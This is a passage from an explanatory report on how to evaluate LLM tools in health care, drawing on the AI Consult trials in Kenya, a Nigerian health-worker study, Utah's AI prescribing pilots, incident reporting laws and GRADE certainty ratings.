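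Most experiments are also short. The conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes about policy and 10 minutes about a donation. In the laboratory trial, participants' belief that LLMs were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while participants without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. A one-day study would have missed both changes. Eight weeks is still too short to show whether years of use make people dependent on a chatbot or erode their skills.

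Detecting rare harms requires far more participants than any of these studies had. Suppose all 997 people who used a model in the medical experiment had been real patients, and none had come to harm. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of such users could still be harmed, or 3,000 in every million.

Some harms are unethical to induce in an experiment of any size. No ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot suspected of encouraging them, or ask novices to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues had to use separate, simplified tasks and supply the equipment and materials, so their participants did not have to set up a laboratory or combine the steps. Researchers can learn about the most serious harms only from substitutes like these, or from what happens to people who already use the systems.

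## Testing and monitoring systems in live services

Few researchers have followed what happens to patients once clinicians use an LLM to treat them. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in live clinical work up to April 2025 and found four. Such studies often measure workload or satisfaction but rarely patients' health. Two larger studies have since examined AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

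### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, see most of Penda's patients. As an officer fills in the medical record, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which looks for mistakes. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

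*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

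Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a cluster-randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics, which they published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who had learned something from the tool would still know it when seeing the next patient.

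The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

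These percentages seem to favour the officers without the tool, but the planned analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, gave an estimate of about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24, while at the Pipeline clinic they saw 90 and 585 respectively.

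A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose the tool lowers the failure rate from 3% to 2.4% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.8% at another. Each group has 10,000 patients, with 8,000 of the tool group but only 2,000 of the comparison group at the first clinic. Treatment then fails for 208 patients in the tool group and 140 in the comparison group, so the tool looks harmful overall even though it helps at both clinics. In the real trial, the adjusted result is weak evidence of a benefit because it is also compatible with no effect, and the raw percentages are even weaker evidence of harm.

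### Why both studies can be right

Where the two studies measured similar things, both found better notes with the tool, and neither showed that patients got better more often. In Korom and colleagues' study, 3.8% of patients were not feeling better eight days later with the tool, compared with 4.3% without it. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. In the trial, a panel of physicians rated 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

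The two studies used different raters. For the first study, OpenAI selected 108 physicians from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya. OpenAI also paid for that study and took part in the analysis. The trial's raters were six Kenyan family physicians, and OpenAI had no role in the trial's design or analysis. These raters also preferred the notes written with the tool, which makes it less likely that the first result came from OpenAI's choice of raters.

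Neither panel examined the patients, though, and the tool changes the notes that raters read. By the end of the first study, the typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. The largest improvement was a 32% fall in history-taking errors, but a rater can't easily tell whether the clinician asked more questions or wrote down more of the answers. Raters also disagreed a good deal, with a kappa of only 0.22 for treatment errors, where 0 is chance agreement.

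Both studies used nearly the same software, version 2 of AI Consult with GPT-4o, although the trial lists a May 2025 release of the model, which came out after the first study ended. The way Penda introduced the tool probably mattered more. During the main period of the first study, managers coached clinicians, tracked how often each one left a red alert unresolved and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% less common with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance.

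The trial had no such incentives. Its panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate, but officers had fully followed only 20% and partly followed 57%. Some officers in the comparison group had probably also used the tool during the first study. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool made fewer of the mistakes that trigger a red alert over time, so some of the benefit may have carried over to the comparison group and narrowed the difference.

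### When a better decision means a healthier patient

A physician's rating of a treatment plan is a surrogate outcome, because it stands in for the patient's recovery. Trials that use surrogates are faster and need fewer patients, but surrogates can mislead badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die and the drugs suppressed those beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but they also killed patients by provoking more dangerous rhythms.

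A better decision is likely to improve a patient's health if the mistake it corrects often causes harm, the correction prevents that harm, and the tool does no other damage. Giving oxygen to an infant whose blood oxygen is low meets the first two conditions. Cancelling an unnecessary antibiotic usually doesn't, because most such patients recover with or without it. The main benefit of cancelling it is slower growth of drug resistance, which helps other people years later and can't appear in a 14-day trial.

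Patients' behaviour can make the worse decision look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication went on to seek care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Some patients may have gone elsewhere because the clinician refused them a drug they wanted but didn't need. A researcher who counted outside visits as failures would have favoured the clinicians who overprescribed.

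Before relying on a surrogate, medical researchers want several trials in which the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved patients' health most. A correlation between the surrogate and health among patients isn't enough, as the heart drugs showed. Evaluators don't yet have such trials for LLM tools, so fewer errors on paper suggest a benefit but don't prove it.

### How many patients a small effect requires

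Even if better decisions did help, the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but the first study suggests that such a large fall was unlikely. If treatment errors caused every failure, and the prevented errors were as dangerous as the rest, a 13% fall in errors would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that would take about 46,000 patients in each group, before any allowance for clustering. The tool could lower the failure rate further only if it prevented the most dangerous errors, which is the purpose of its red alerts.

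The difference between 2.0% and 2.2% is smaller still. The formula used earlier for the laboratory trial gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it:

n ≈ 7.84 × [0.020 × 0.980 + 0.022 × 0.978] / (0.022 − 0.020)² ≈ 81,000

Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The researchers allowed for this with a design effect of 1.5, which raises the number of patients needed to about 121,000 per group. At the trial's pace of 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, enrolling both groups would take almost six years, and the result would apply to a model that Penda had probably replaced long before.

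Running the trial for longer with the same officers wouldn't work either. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer implies a correlation of about 0.0056 between patients of the same officer. With 52 officers per group, the effective sample size can't exceed 52/0.0056, or about 9,300, however many patients each officer sees. The researchers would instead need roughly 1,340 officers per group, each seeing 90 patients.

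A trial needs fewer patients if they are more likely to do badly. Telling a bad-outcome rate of 20% from one of 22%, the same relative difference, takes about 6,500 patients per group before allowing for clustering. But a result from very sick patients might not apply to a primary care clinic, where most illnesses are minor. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes that many of these illnesses clear up by themselves, which leaves little room for a tool to improve the outcome.

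The trial's size also limits what it can show about safety. During the study 27 patients went into hospital and six died, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut these events by two thirds or nearly doubled them. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but its discussion states that the lack of a difference is not evidence that the two groups were equally safe.

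### Checking the plan against the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked treatment plans without relying only on the notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a plan, received comments from an LLM and wrote a second version. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, so neither version affected the patient's care. The physician later rated both versions without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

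The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the LLM's comments, and said after 95% of visits that the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had met the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. The physicians' ratings cover only 450 patients, because a software fault initially meant that they always saw the original plan first.

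Academic physicians, who read the notes but never met the patients, reviewed 59 cases chosen because the on-site physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two versions. By their ratings, the LLM reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points by the on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients. The smaller reduction could easily be due to chance.

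Much of this disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM had prompted changes to the plan. The study can't show which group was right. The academics had more training and may have given more weight to the risk of strokes and heart attacks years later. The on-site physicians may have known that a particular patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take long-term medication.

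The laboratory results, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion, were mixed. With the LLM, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative but more negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not find significantly more disease. Of the 27 anaemia tests added after the LLM's comments, one (about 4%) was positive, while about 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had an abnormal result. The tests for these three conditions showed no sign of the improvement that the academics saw in the notes. The tests did not measure blood pressure, where the academics saw most of the benefit.

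Abaluck and colleagues also examined whether the health workers filtered out bad advice. The LLM made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient, 53% of which would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer. They therefore chose only slightly better than chance, which is a reason to test human oversight before relying on it.

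These findings don't transfer directly to Kenya, because AI Consult gives feedback during the consultation, when a clinician can still ask another question or take a temperature that was missed. The Nigerian health workers had already drafted a full plan before they got feedback. But both Kenyan panels also judged care from written records, so their ratings could overstate the benefit in the same way.

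### Staged release

An operator can limit the damage from an unknown fault by starting with few patients and close supervision. Penda did this with AI Consult, auditing 100 cases from an early version before building the one that both studies used. In the first study it also ran the tool in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, recording the alerts but showing them to nobody.

Utah is introducing a prescribing AI in stages, with less physician review at each stage. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The *Agreement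 Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of serious errors at each stage. If the physician finds none in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If there are still none after 500, the bound is 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but is far too high for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

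The last stage is the least likely to detect errors. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, one in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the physician checks 10% of all prescriptions. The physician would find a serious error about once every 50 weeks, which is nearly the length of the pilot. To improve on this, operators can check more of the unusual cases, such as patients who take other medicines, and decide in advance how many errors would return the system to an earlier stage. A new model version should also go back a stage, since the earlier results came from a different system.

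Utah's older pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers a wider range of treatments, with an AI that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians are to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. That averages fewer than seven patients per drug, so a fault that affects one drug could easily go unnoticed.

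Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and overall at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Because approvals did not get a second review, this process could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The physicians judged each case from the information that the AI had gathered, so they could miss anything it had failed to ask about, as could the academic reviewers in Nigeria.

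### Incident reports

After a system is released, operators and regulators depend largely on people reporting what goes wrong. Drug safety has used such reports since the 1960s, while laws on reporting AI incidents are new. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's applies from January 2027 to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

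| | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for approved drugs | A serious reaction that the label doesn't mention, even if nobody knows whether the drug caused it | Manufacturer | 15 days |
| AI Consult trial | Any serious adverse event, including every death | Researchers | 48 hours |
| California | A "critical safety incident" | AI developer | 15 days |
| New York | A critical safety incident | Large AI developer | 72 hours |

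The rules for drugs and AI differ more in what must be reported than in how quickly. A drug company has to report a serious reaction without waiting for proof that its product caused it. California's AI law covers much rarer events, such as an injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company would not normally have to report that its chatbot told someone having a heart attack to stay at home, or even that it gave bad advice in 1,000 separate cases, if no single incident met the law's definition. AI reporting laws may help governments respond to disasters, but the reports won't show how often chatbots harm individual patients.

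Reports also lack a denominator, the number of people who used the product. A chatbot with 30 reports of harm has fewer reports per user than one with 10 if it has ten times as many users. Drug regulators can estimate use from sales or prescriptions. For a chatbot, usually only the company knows how many people asked about their health. Artsi and colleagues found that even published studies often mix different denominators and periods, which makes comparison hard.

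During the first AI Consult study at Penda, staff filed seven safety reports from 20,589 visits with the tool and five from 18,990 visits without it. The rate was about 1.3 times as high with the tool, but because there were so few reports, the confidence interval for that ratio runs from roughly 0.4 to 4. The comparison therefore can't show whether the tool made care safer or more dangerous.

Under-reporting is also a problem, as it is for drugs. The two Kenyan studies give a rough idea of how many deaths staff reports can miss. In the trial, where researchers phoned patients, six of 9,691 died. At that rate, about 25 patients would have died after the visits in the first study, but staff reported only two deaths. Most of the other deaths were probably unrelated to the quality of care, so staff had no reason to report them. But someone would have had to know about those deaths to judge whether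 they were related to care.

Drug-safety analysts have a partial remedy for the missing denominator, the *proportional reporting ratio*. It compares how large a share of a product's reports concerns one kind of harm with the share for all other products:

ratio = (share of this product's reports that concern the harm) / (same share for other products)

If 20 of 200 reports about one chatbot concern delayed emergency care, compared with 100 of 5,000 reports about other chatbots, the shares are 10% and 2%, a ratio of 5. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't estimate risk, because a news story about one delayed ambulance could prompt many similar reports. The method also needs a large shared database that codes every report the same way. Drug regulators have had such databases for decades, but chatbot users have no equivalent place to report bad medical advice.

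One advantage AI systems have over drugs is that the operator can keep an exact record of what the system did. In the first Kenyan study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. The shadow-mode record showed that AI Consult had raised several red alerts that nobody could see. In the group with the tool, an infant with low blood oxygen died although the tool had recommended oxygen. Investigators couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because Penda was not yet recording acknowledgments and because red alerts didn't always appear. These two cases can't show how often the tool saves lives, but the second points to a specific fault in how the tool displayed its warnings, which an average over thousands of visits would not have revealed.

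### Loneliness and AI companions

Some possible harms develop too gradually for anyone to report as an incident, so researchers use surveys to look for them. In November 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media) described a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness than others.

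AI companions may make people lonely, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Or lonely people may turn to AI because they have nobody to talk to. A third factor, such as depression or a move to a new city, could lead to both loneliness and AI use. The survey can't separate these explanations.

An invented example shows how large a gap in loneliness can appear between users and non-users when AI has no effect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them use AI as a friend, compared with a quarter of the other 700. Then 150 of the 325 users are lonely (46%), compared with 150 of the 675 non-users (22%). If AI friends then ended the loneliness of 30 of the lonely users, 37% of users would still be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users, even though the AI had helped.

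The survey suggests that AI companions don't mainly serve young people without friends. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% had all used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the respondents who had done so. But people with close friends can also be lonely, so this doesn't establish how AI companions affect them.

Researchers could measure loneliness before people start using an AI companion and again months later, which would show whether the loneliness or the use came first. Worsening depression could still cause both, so a stronger design would randomly offer some willing participants access and ask others to wait.

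## Comparing findings from fields with different standards of evidence

An evaluator who has used several of these methods may have a benchmark score, an odds ratio from a trial, a rating gap between Black and white names, and a few incident reports. To judge which problem is the biggest, the evaluator has to check whether the findings concern comparable questions and how certain each one is.

### Setting two findings side by side

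Medical researchers define a question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome, or PICO. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) advises reviewers to write down the PICO of their own question and compare it with the PICO of each study as it was carried out. A study's plan can be misleading, because researchers who wanted a varied group of patients may have enrolled only low-risk ones.

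With LLMs, the intervention is a system whose model, instructions and tools can all change, so the date matters too. An evaluator can compare two findings in four steps:

1. For each finding, write down the system, population, comparison, outcome and time.
2. Do the same for the decision that the findings are supposed to inform.
3. Mark every mismatch, and judge whether it would probably change the result.
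4. Compare the sizes only if the remaining mismatches are unlikely to matter.

The table does the first step for Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots and Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit.

| | Medical chatbot trial | Hiring audit |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ in conversation with a person | Five models that each rated written applications |
| Population | 1,298 UK adults who imagined being ill | 12 invented job applicants |
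| Comparison | People with their usual resources against people with a chatbot | Black names against white names |
| Outcome | Naming a relevant medical condition | A rating from 1 to 5 |
| Time | Right after the conversation, with models from 2024 | Immediately, with newer models |
| Result | Odds ratio of 1.76 | Gap of 0.047 points |

The two findings differ in every row, so the procedure stops before comparing their sizes. A common statistical conversion still makes that comparison easy.

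### Why a common scale is not enough

Researchers can turn an odds ratio into a number of standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

d = ln(OR) × √3/π

The formula assumes that each yes-or-no result comes from a hidden score, and that a person succeeds when this score passes a threshold. If the hidden scores follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, their standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81, on the log-odds scale. Dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81 then gives the gap in standard deviations. For the medical trial this is 0.565/1.81, or about 0.31. The gap in the hiring audit is about 0.04 standard deviations, so the medical result looks about eight times worse.

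That conclusion would be wrong, partly because it mistakes the direction of the effects. The odds ratio of 1.76 measures how much better people did without a chatbot than with one. The hiring gap slightly favoured Black applicants, and it compares two groups that the same models rated. Neither result is evidence about the question the other study addressed.

The standard deviations also measure different things. In the hiring audit, they depend on how much the ratings of the invented applications varied. If the researchers had written applications of more similar quality, and the ratings had varied half as much, the same 0.047-point gap would have been about 0.08 standard deviations, even though the models' treatment of Black applicants would not have changed.

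Equal values of d can also correspond to very different numbers of people. An odds ratio of 1.76 converts to a d of 0.31 standard deviations, whether the outcome is common or rare. If 34% of chatbot users name a relevant condition, that odds ratio implies that about 48% of the comparison group do, a difference of 14 percentage points. If only 1% of chatbot users did, it would imply 1.7% of the comparison group, a difference of less than one point.

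Finally, a small shift can have larger consequences than a large one. Suppose an employer interviews the top 10% of applicants and a biased model lowers one racial group's scores by 0.04 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 9.3% of that group get an interview instead of 10%, so about seven in every 1,000 applicants from the group lose an interview because of their race. In the medical trial, by contrast, the people who named fewer relevant conditions did not choose a significantly worse level of care.

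The conversion is useful when two studies address the same question but measure the outcome on different scales. One trial of a symptom checker might report the number of correct decisions and another a score from 0 to 10. Even then, readers will usually understand the result better as the number of people per 1,000 who are better or worse off.

### How GRADE rates certainty

GRADE is the system that medical reviewers use most often to rate how much to trust a result. They rate their certainty in all the evidence about one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. The rating expresses how confident they are that the true effect lies in a stated range, such as "at least five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients". *Core GRADE 4* (2025) explains that evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from non-randomized studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating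 by one level for a serious problem, or two for a very serious one.

| Reason to lower certainty | What it means | Example with LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study may have distorted its result | The first study of AI Consult had no follow-up data for about 60% of patients |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | One audit finds a disadvantage for women in triage and a similar one does not |
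| Indirectness | The studies answer a somewhat different question | Physicians rate the notes, but the question is whether patients recover |
| Imprecision | The interval includes values that would lead to different decisions | The laboratory trial was compatible with LLMs greatly reducing or greatly increasing success |
| Publication bias | Unpublished results probably differ from published ones | A company releases only the tests that its product passed |

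*Core GRADE 4* advises suspecting publication bias when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies. Much of the evidence about commercial chatbots comes from tests by their developers, who can run many evaluations at little cost and choose which to publish.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomized evidence, usually for one of three reasons. The first is a very large effect. The rise in malformations after thalidomide, for example, was too large to attribute easily to other differences between the mothers. *Incidence and mortality of acute aflatoxicosis*, a review of poisoning by a mould toxin, treats an effect as large if it cuts risk by more than half. The second reason is a dose-response pattern, in which more exposure brings more of the effect. The third is that the likely biases would have hidden the effect. If the users of a symptom checker were healthier than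 other people and still had more missed emergencies, their better health could not explain the result.

Indirectness matters most for LLMs because evaluators nearly always have evidence about a slightly different system or group of users. Guyatt and colleagues are concerned mainly about surrogate outcomes, unsuitable comparison groups and participants who didn't follow the treatment. They do not lower the rating for every mismatch, noting that a treatment's relative effect seldom depends on traits such as age or ethnicity.

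They also warn reviewers against concluding that there is "no evidence" when the only evidence is indirect. One team wanted to know whether mechanical heart valves, which require long-term blood thinners, cause more bleeding than tissue valves in people on dialysis. The direct evidence was very uncertain, so the team used five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients, where bleeding was about three times as frequent as with a placebo (95% interval 1.46 to 6.13 times). The team lowered its certainty rating because the patients were different, but the rating was still moderate. An evaluator could similarly use results from a related LLM tool and explain why the effect should carry over.

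### Rating the claim "this tool improves patient outcomes"

The evidence on AI Consult, the tool that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya, is unusually good for an LLM system. Agweyu and colleagues' randomized trial starts at high certainty as evidence for the claim that the version tested lowers treatment failure within 14 days in clinics like Penda's. Blinded interviewers limited one source of bias, and the planned analysis adjusted for the uneven spread of patients across clinics.

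The trial's main weakness is imprecision. About 2% of cases in the comparison group were failures, and the trial's interval runs from about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients to two more. A clinic might pay for a tool that prevented nine failures but reject one that added two. Lowering the certainty rating by one level for imprecision leaves it at moderate at best, and a stricter reviewer could lower it further. A hospital that wanted to use a different model with sicker patients would have to lower it again for indirectness.

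The physicians' favourable ratings of the notes are good evidence that clinicians with the tool write better treatment plans, but they do not raise certainty about the outcome that matters most to patients. Reviewers who rated both claims together would be counting evidence about written notes as evidence about that outcome.

Published GRADE assessments of LLMs have mostly reached lower ratings. *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots* combined one randomized trial and three cohort studies of chatbots that judged patients' risks before surgery. The reviewers started their rating at low, because most of the studies were not randomized, and ended at very low. The chatbots agreed with anesthesiologists in 3,199 of 3,607 cases. The table lists the anesthesiologists as correct in every case because their judgment was the reference answer. The comparison therefore can't show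 that a chatbot is better than an anesthesiologist, even if it is, and is not direct evidence of whether surgery becomes safer.

Education studies have the same weakness. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* rated the certainty of its evidence as very low, and about half of the studies it reviewed did not give the questions to students. *Use of large language models for providing automated feedback in medical imaging* rated the certainty of its evidence as low to very low, and cautions that satisfaction, time saved and agreement with experts don't necessarily show that students have learned anything lasting.

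### Rating the claim "this model does not discriminate by race"

No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, so this claim needs a margin before reviewers can rate it with GRADE. A narrow version might be that replacing a white name with a Black one changes the ratings of the applications in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit by less than 0.09 points. The researchers changed only the name, which controls for other differences at least as well as randomization does, so the evidence can reasonably start at high certainty. Their upper bound fell just inside the margin, and a few more applications could have pushed it past, so a cautious reviewer might lower the rating by one level.

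The claim that a model does not discriminate by race is much broader. It covers real applicants, whose race may be apparent from dialect, schools or neighbourhoods as well as names. Tonneau and colleagues found that names are a poor substitute for the other cues. A model's rating of an applicant is also only a surrogate for whether the applicant gets a job. These mismatches don't weaken the evidence for the narrow claim, but they justify lowering certainty about the broad claim by two levels for indirectness. The same audit's rankings of loan applicants and patients were too imprecise to exclude gaps of the size it was meant to detect, so certainty about the broad claim is very low.

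GRADE also fits this kind of claim less well than a claim about treatment. Medical reviewers usually want an average effect, which can be good even if a drug fails a few patients. But a broad claim of fairness is false if there is discrimination in even one important use, no matter how many audits of other uses find none.

### Evidence that GRADE was not designed for

A benchmark usually doesn't compare a group that receives the system with one that doesn't, so GRADE's distinction between trials and non-randomized studies doesn't apply. The most similar medical study is one that measures how accurately a diagnostic test detects a disease, and GRADE has separate rules for those studies. Reviewers have also had trouble applying other medical hierarchies. In 2024, *Assessing the research landscape and clinical utility of large language models* applied the evidence levels of the Oxford Centre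 for Evidence-Based Medicine to its 55 included studies, but listed several as "N/A" instead of giving them a level.

Rating all benchmarks as very low would be no better, because it would put a quiz of twenty exam questions on the same level as NOHARM's specialist-reviewed consultations. Both are indirect evidence about patients' health, but NOHARM is much better evidence about the quality of a model's advice.

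Red-team findings fit even less well, because they usually show that a failure is possible. When a tester gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot, a control group would add little. Researchers learn more by checking whether the attack works again, whether it works on the version people use, and whether the instructions would help someone do harm.

A single reproduced failure can be nearly conclusive evidence that a problem can occur, but weak evidence of how common it is. For example, ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when researchers added normal laboratory results to a case about suicidal thoughts. This shows that irrelevant information could suppress the warning, but gives almost no information about how often that happens to users. Doctors reason similarly about individual patients. If a rash clears up when someone stops taking a drug and returns when they start again, the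 drug is the likely cause, although one patient can't show how common the reaction is.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it well | How useful GRADE is |
|---|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | A failure that others can reproduce on the version in use | Barely |
| It fails this often | A representative sample of real cases with accurate scoring | Partly, for indirectness and imprecision |
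| It treats groups alike within a margin | Matched cases with several cues, and data on real decisions | Partly, once someone has set the margin |
| It improves people's health | A randomized comparison that follows patients | Very |

### What happens when reviewers pool results

When several studies have measured the same effect, reviewers can combine them in a *meta-analysis*. The standard method weights each study by its precision:

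pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × effectᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

The standard error (SE) is the typical size of a study's sampling error. Suppose one triage tool prevents 4 missed emergencies per 100 patients and another causes 4, each with a standard error of 1. The pooled effect is zero, with an interval from about -1.4 to 1.4. This looks like precise evidence that triage tools make no difference, although neither tool's effect is close to zero.

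*Heterogeneity* is variation in results beyond what sampling error would produce. Reviewers often report it as I², the estimated share of the variation that chance doesn't explain:

I² = (Q − df)/Q, with Q = Σwᵢ(effectᵢ − pooled effect)²

Here df is the number of studies minus one. In the example Q is 32, so I² is 31/32, or 97%. A *random-effects* model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, widens the interval to about 8 either way. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but a hospital would learn more by investigating why the two tools differ.

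LLM studies often measure different things. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 studies and sorted their results into 11 domains, such as accuracy, fairness and privacy. Some results were percentages, and others were expert ratings, measures of agreement or readability scores. The review summarised each type of result separately and did not attempt a formal meta-analysis, but it also converted all the results to a scale from 0 to 1 for a rough comparison.

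On this scale the average was 0.73 for accuracy, 0.82 for preventing misinformation and 0.58 for fairness and inclusiveness. These averages are hard to compare because the same score can mean different things. For example, a text at the middle of the readability scale and a model that gets half its diagnoses wrong both score 0.5. Even within accuracy, the median was 0.85 for results from rating scales and 0.72 for percentages, so the type of scale alone could account for a difference as large as many of those between domains.

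The fairness score has a more basic problem because Matsuoka and colleagues used keywords to assign results to domains. The keywords for fairness and inclusiveness included "concise" and "comprehensive" as well as "bias" and "fair", so a study that asked doctors whether an answer was too long could count as a study of fairness. Matsuoka and colleagues interpret the average of 0.58 as a sign that models struggle to produce equitable answers, and suggest that biased training data may explain a lower score in surgery. The scores can't support either conclusion without a separate analysis of the studies that compared groups of people.

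The keywords probably also inflate the share of studies that appear to examine fairness, which was 37.7%. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites an earlier review of 519 studies by Bedi and colleagues in which the share was 15.8%. The two reviews covered different studies, so differences in how they defined fairness may not explain the whole gap.

Matsuoka and colleagues checked their sorting with an automated test and found almost perfect agreement (kappa = 0.985). This shows that the software applied the keywords consistently, but not that "concise" belongs under fairness, which is a question of validity. They also replaced the usual assessment of bias with a five-point index of how fully each study reported its methods, because expert judgment would have been impractical for so many studies. But a study can name its model, version and sample size and still have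 a badly biased design.

Their clearest finding is that two of the 247 studies measured privacy protection and none measured security, and this doesn't depend on the common scale. The search ended in January 2025, so newer studies may have started to fill these gaps.

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, avoided a single score by sorting 4,609 studies according to the realism of the task:

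| Type of evidence | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |

Of the 4,609 studies, only 19 were prospective randomized trials with real patient data, and at least a quarter had fewer than 30 cases or participants.

These tiers rank realism, which is only one part of certainty. A study of old hospital records uses real patient data, but it can't show that a tool improves care. Chen and colleagues also report that LLMs outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and that the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. A comparison with ten medical students has the same weight in that figure as one with a thousand specialists, and the figure would change if researchers published more exam-style studies, even if no model improved.

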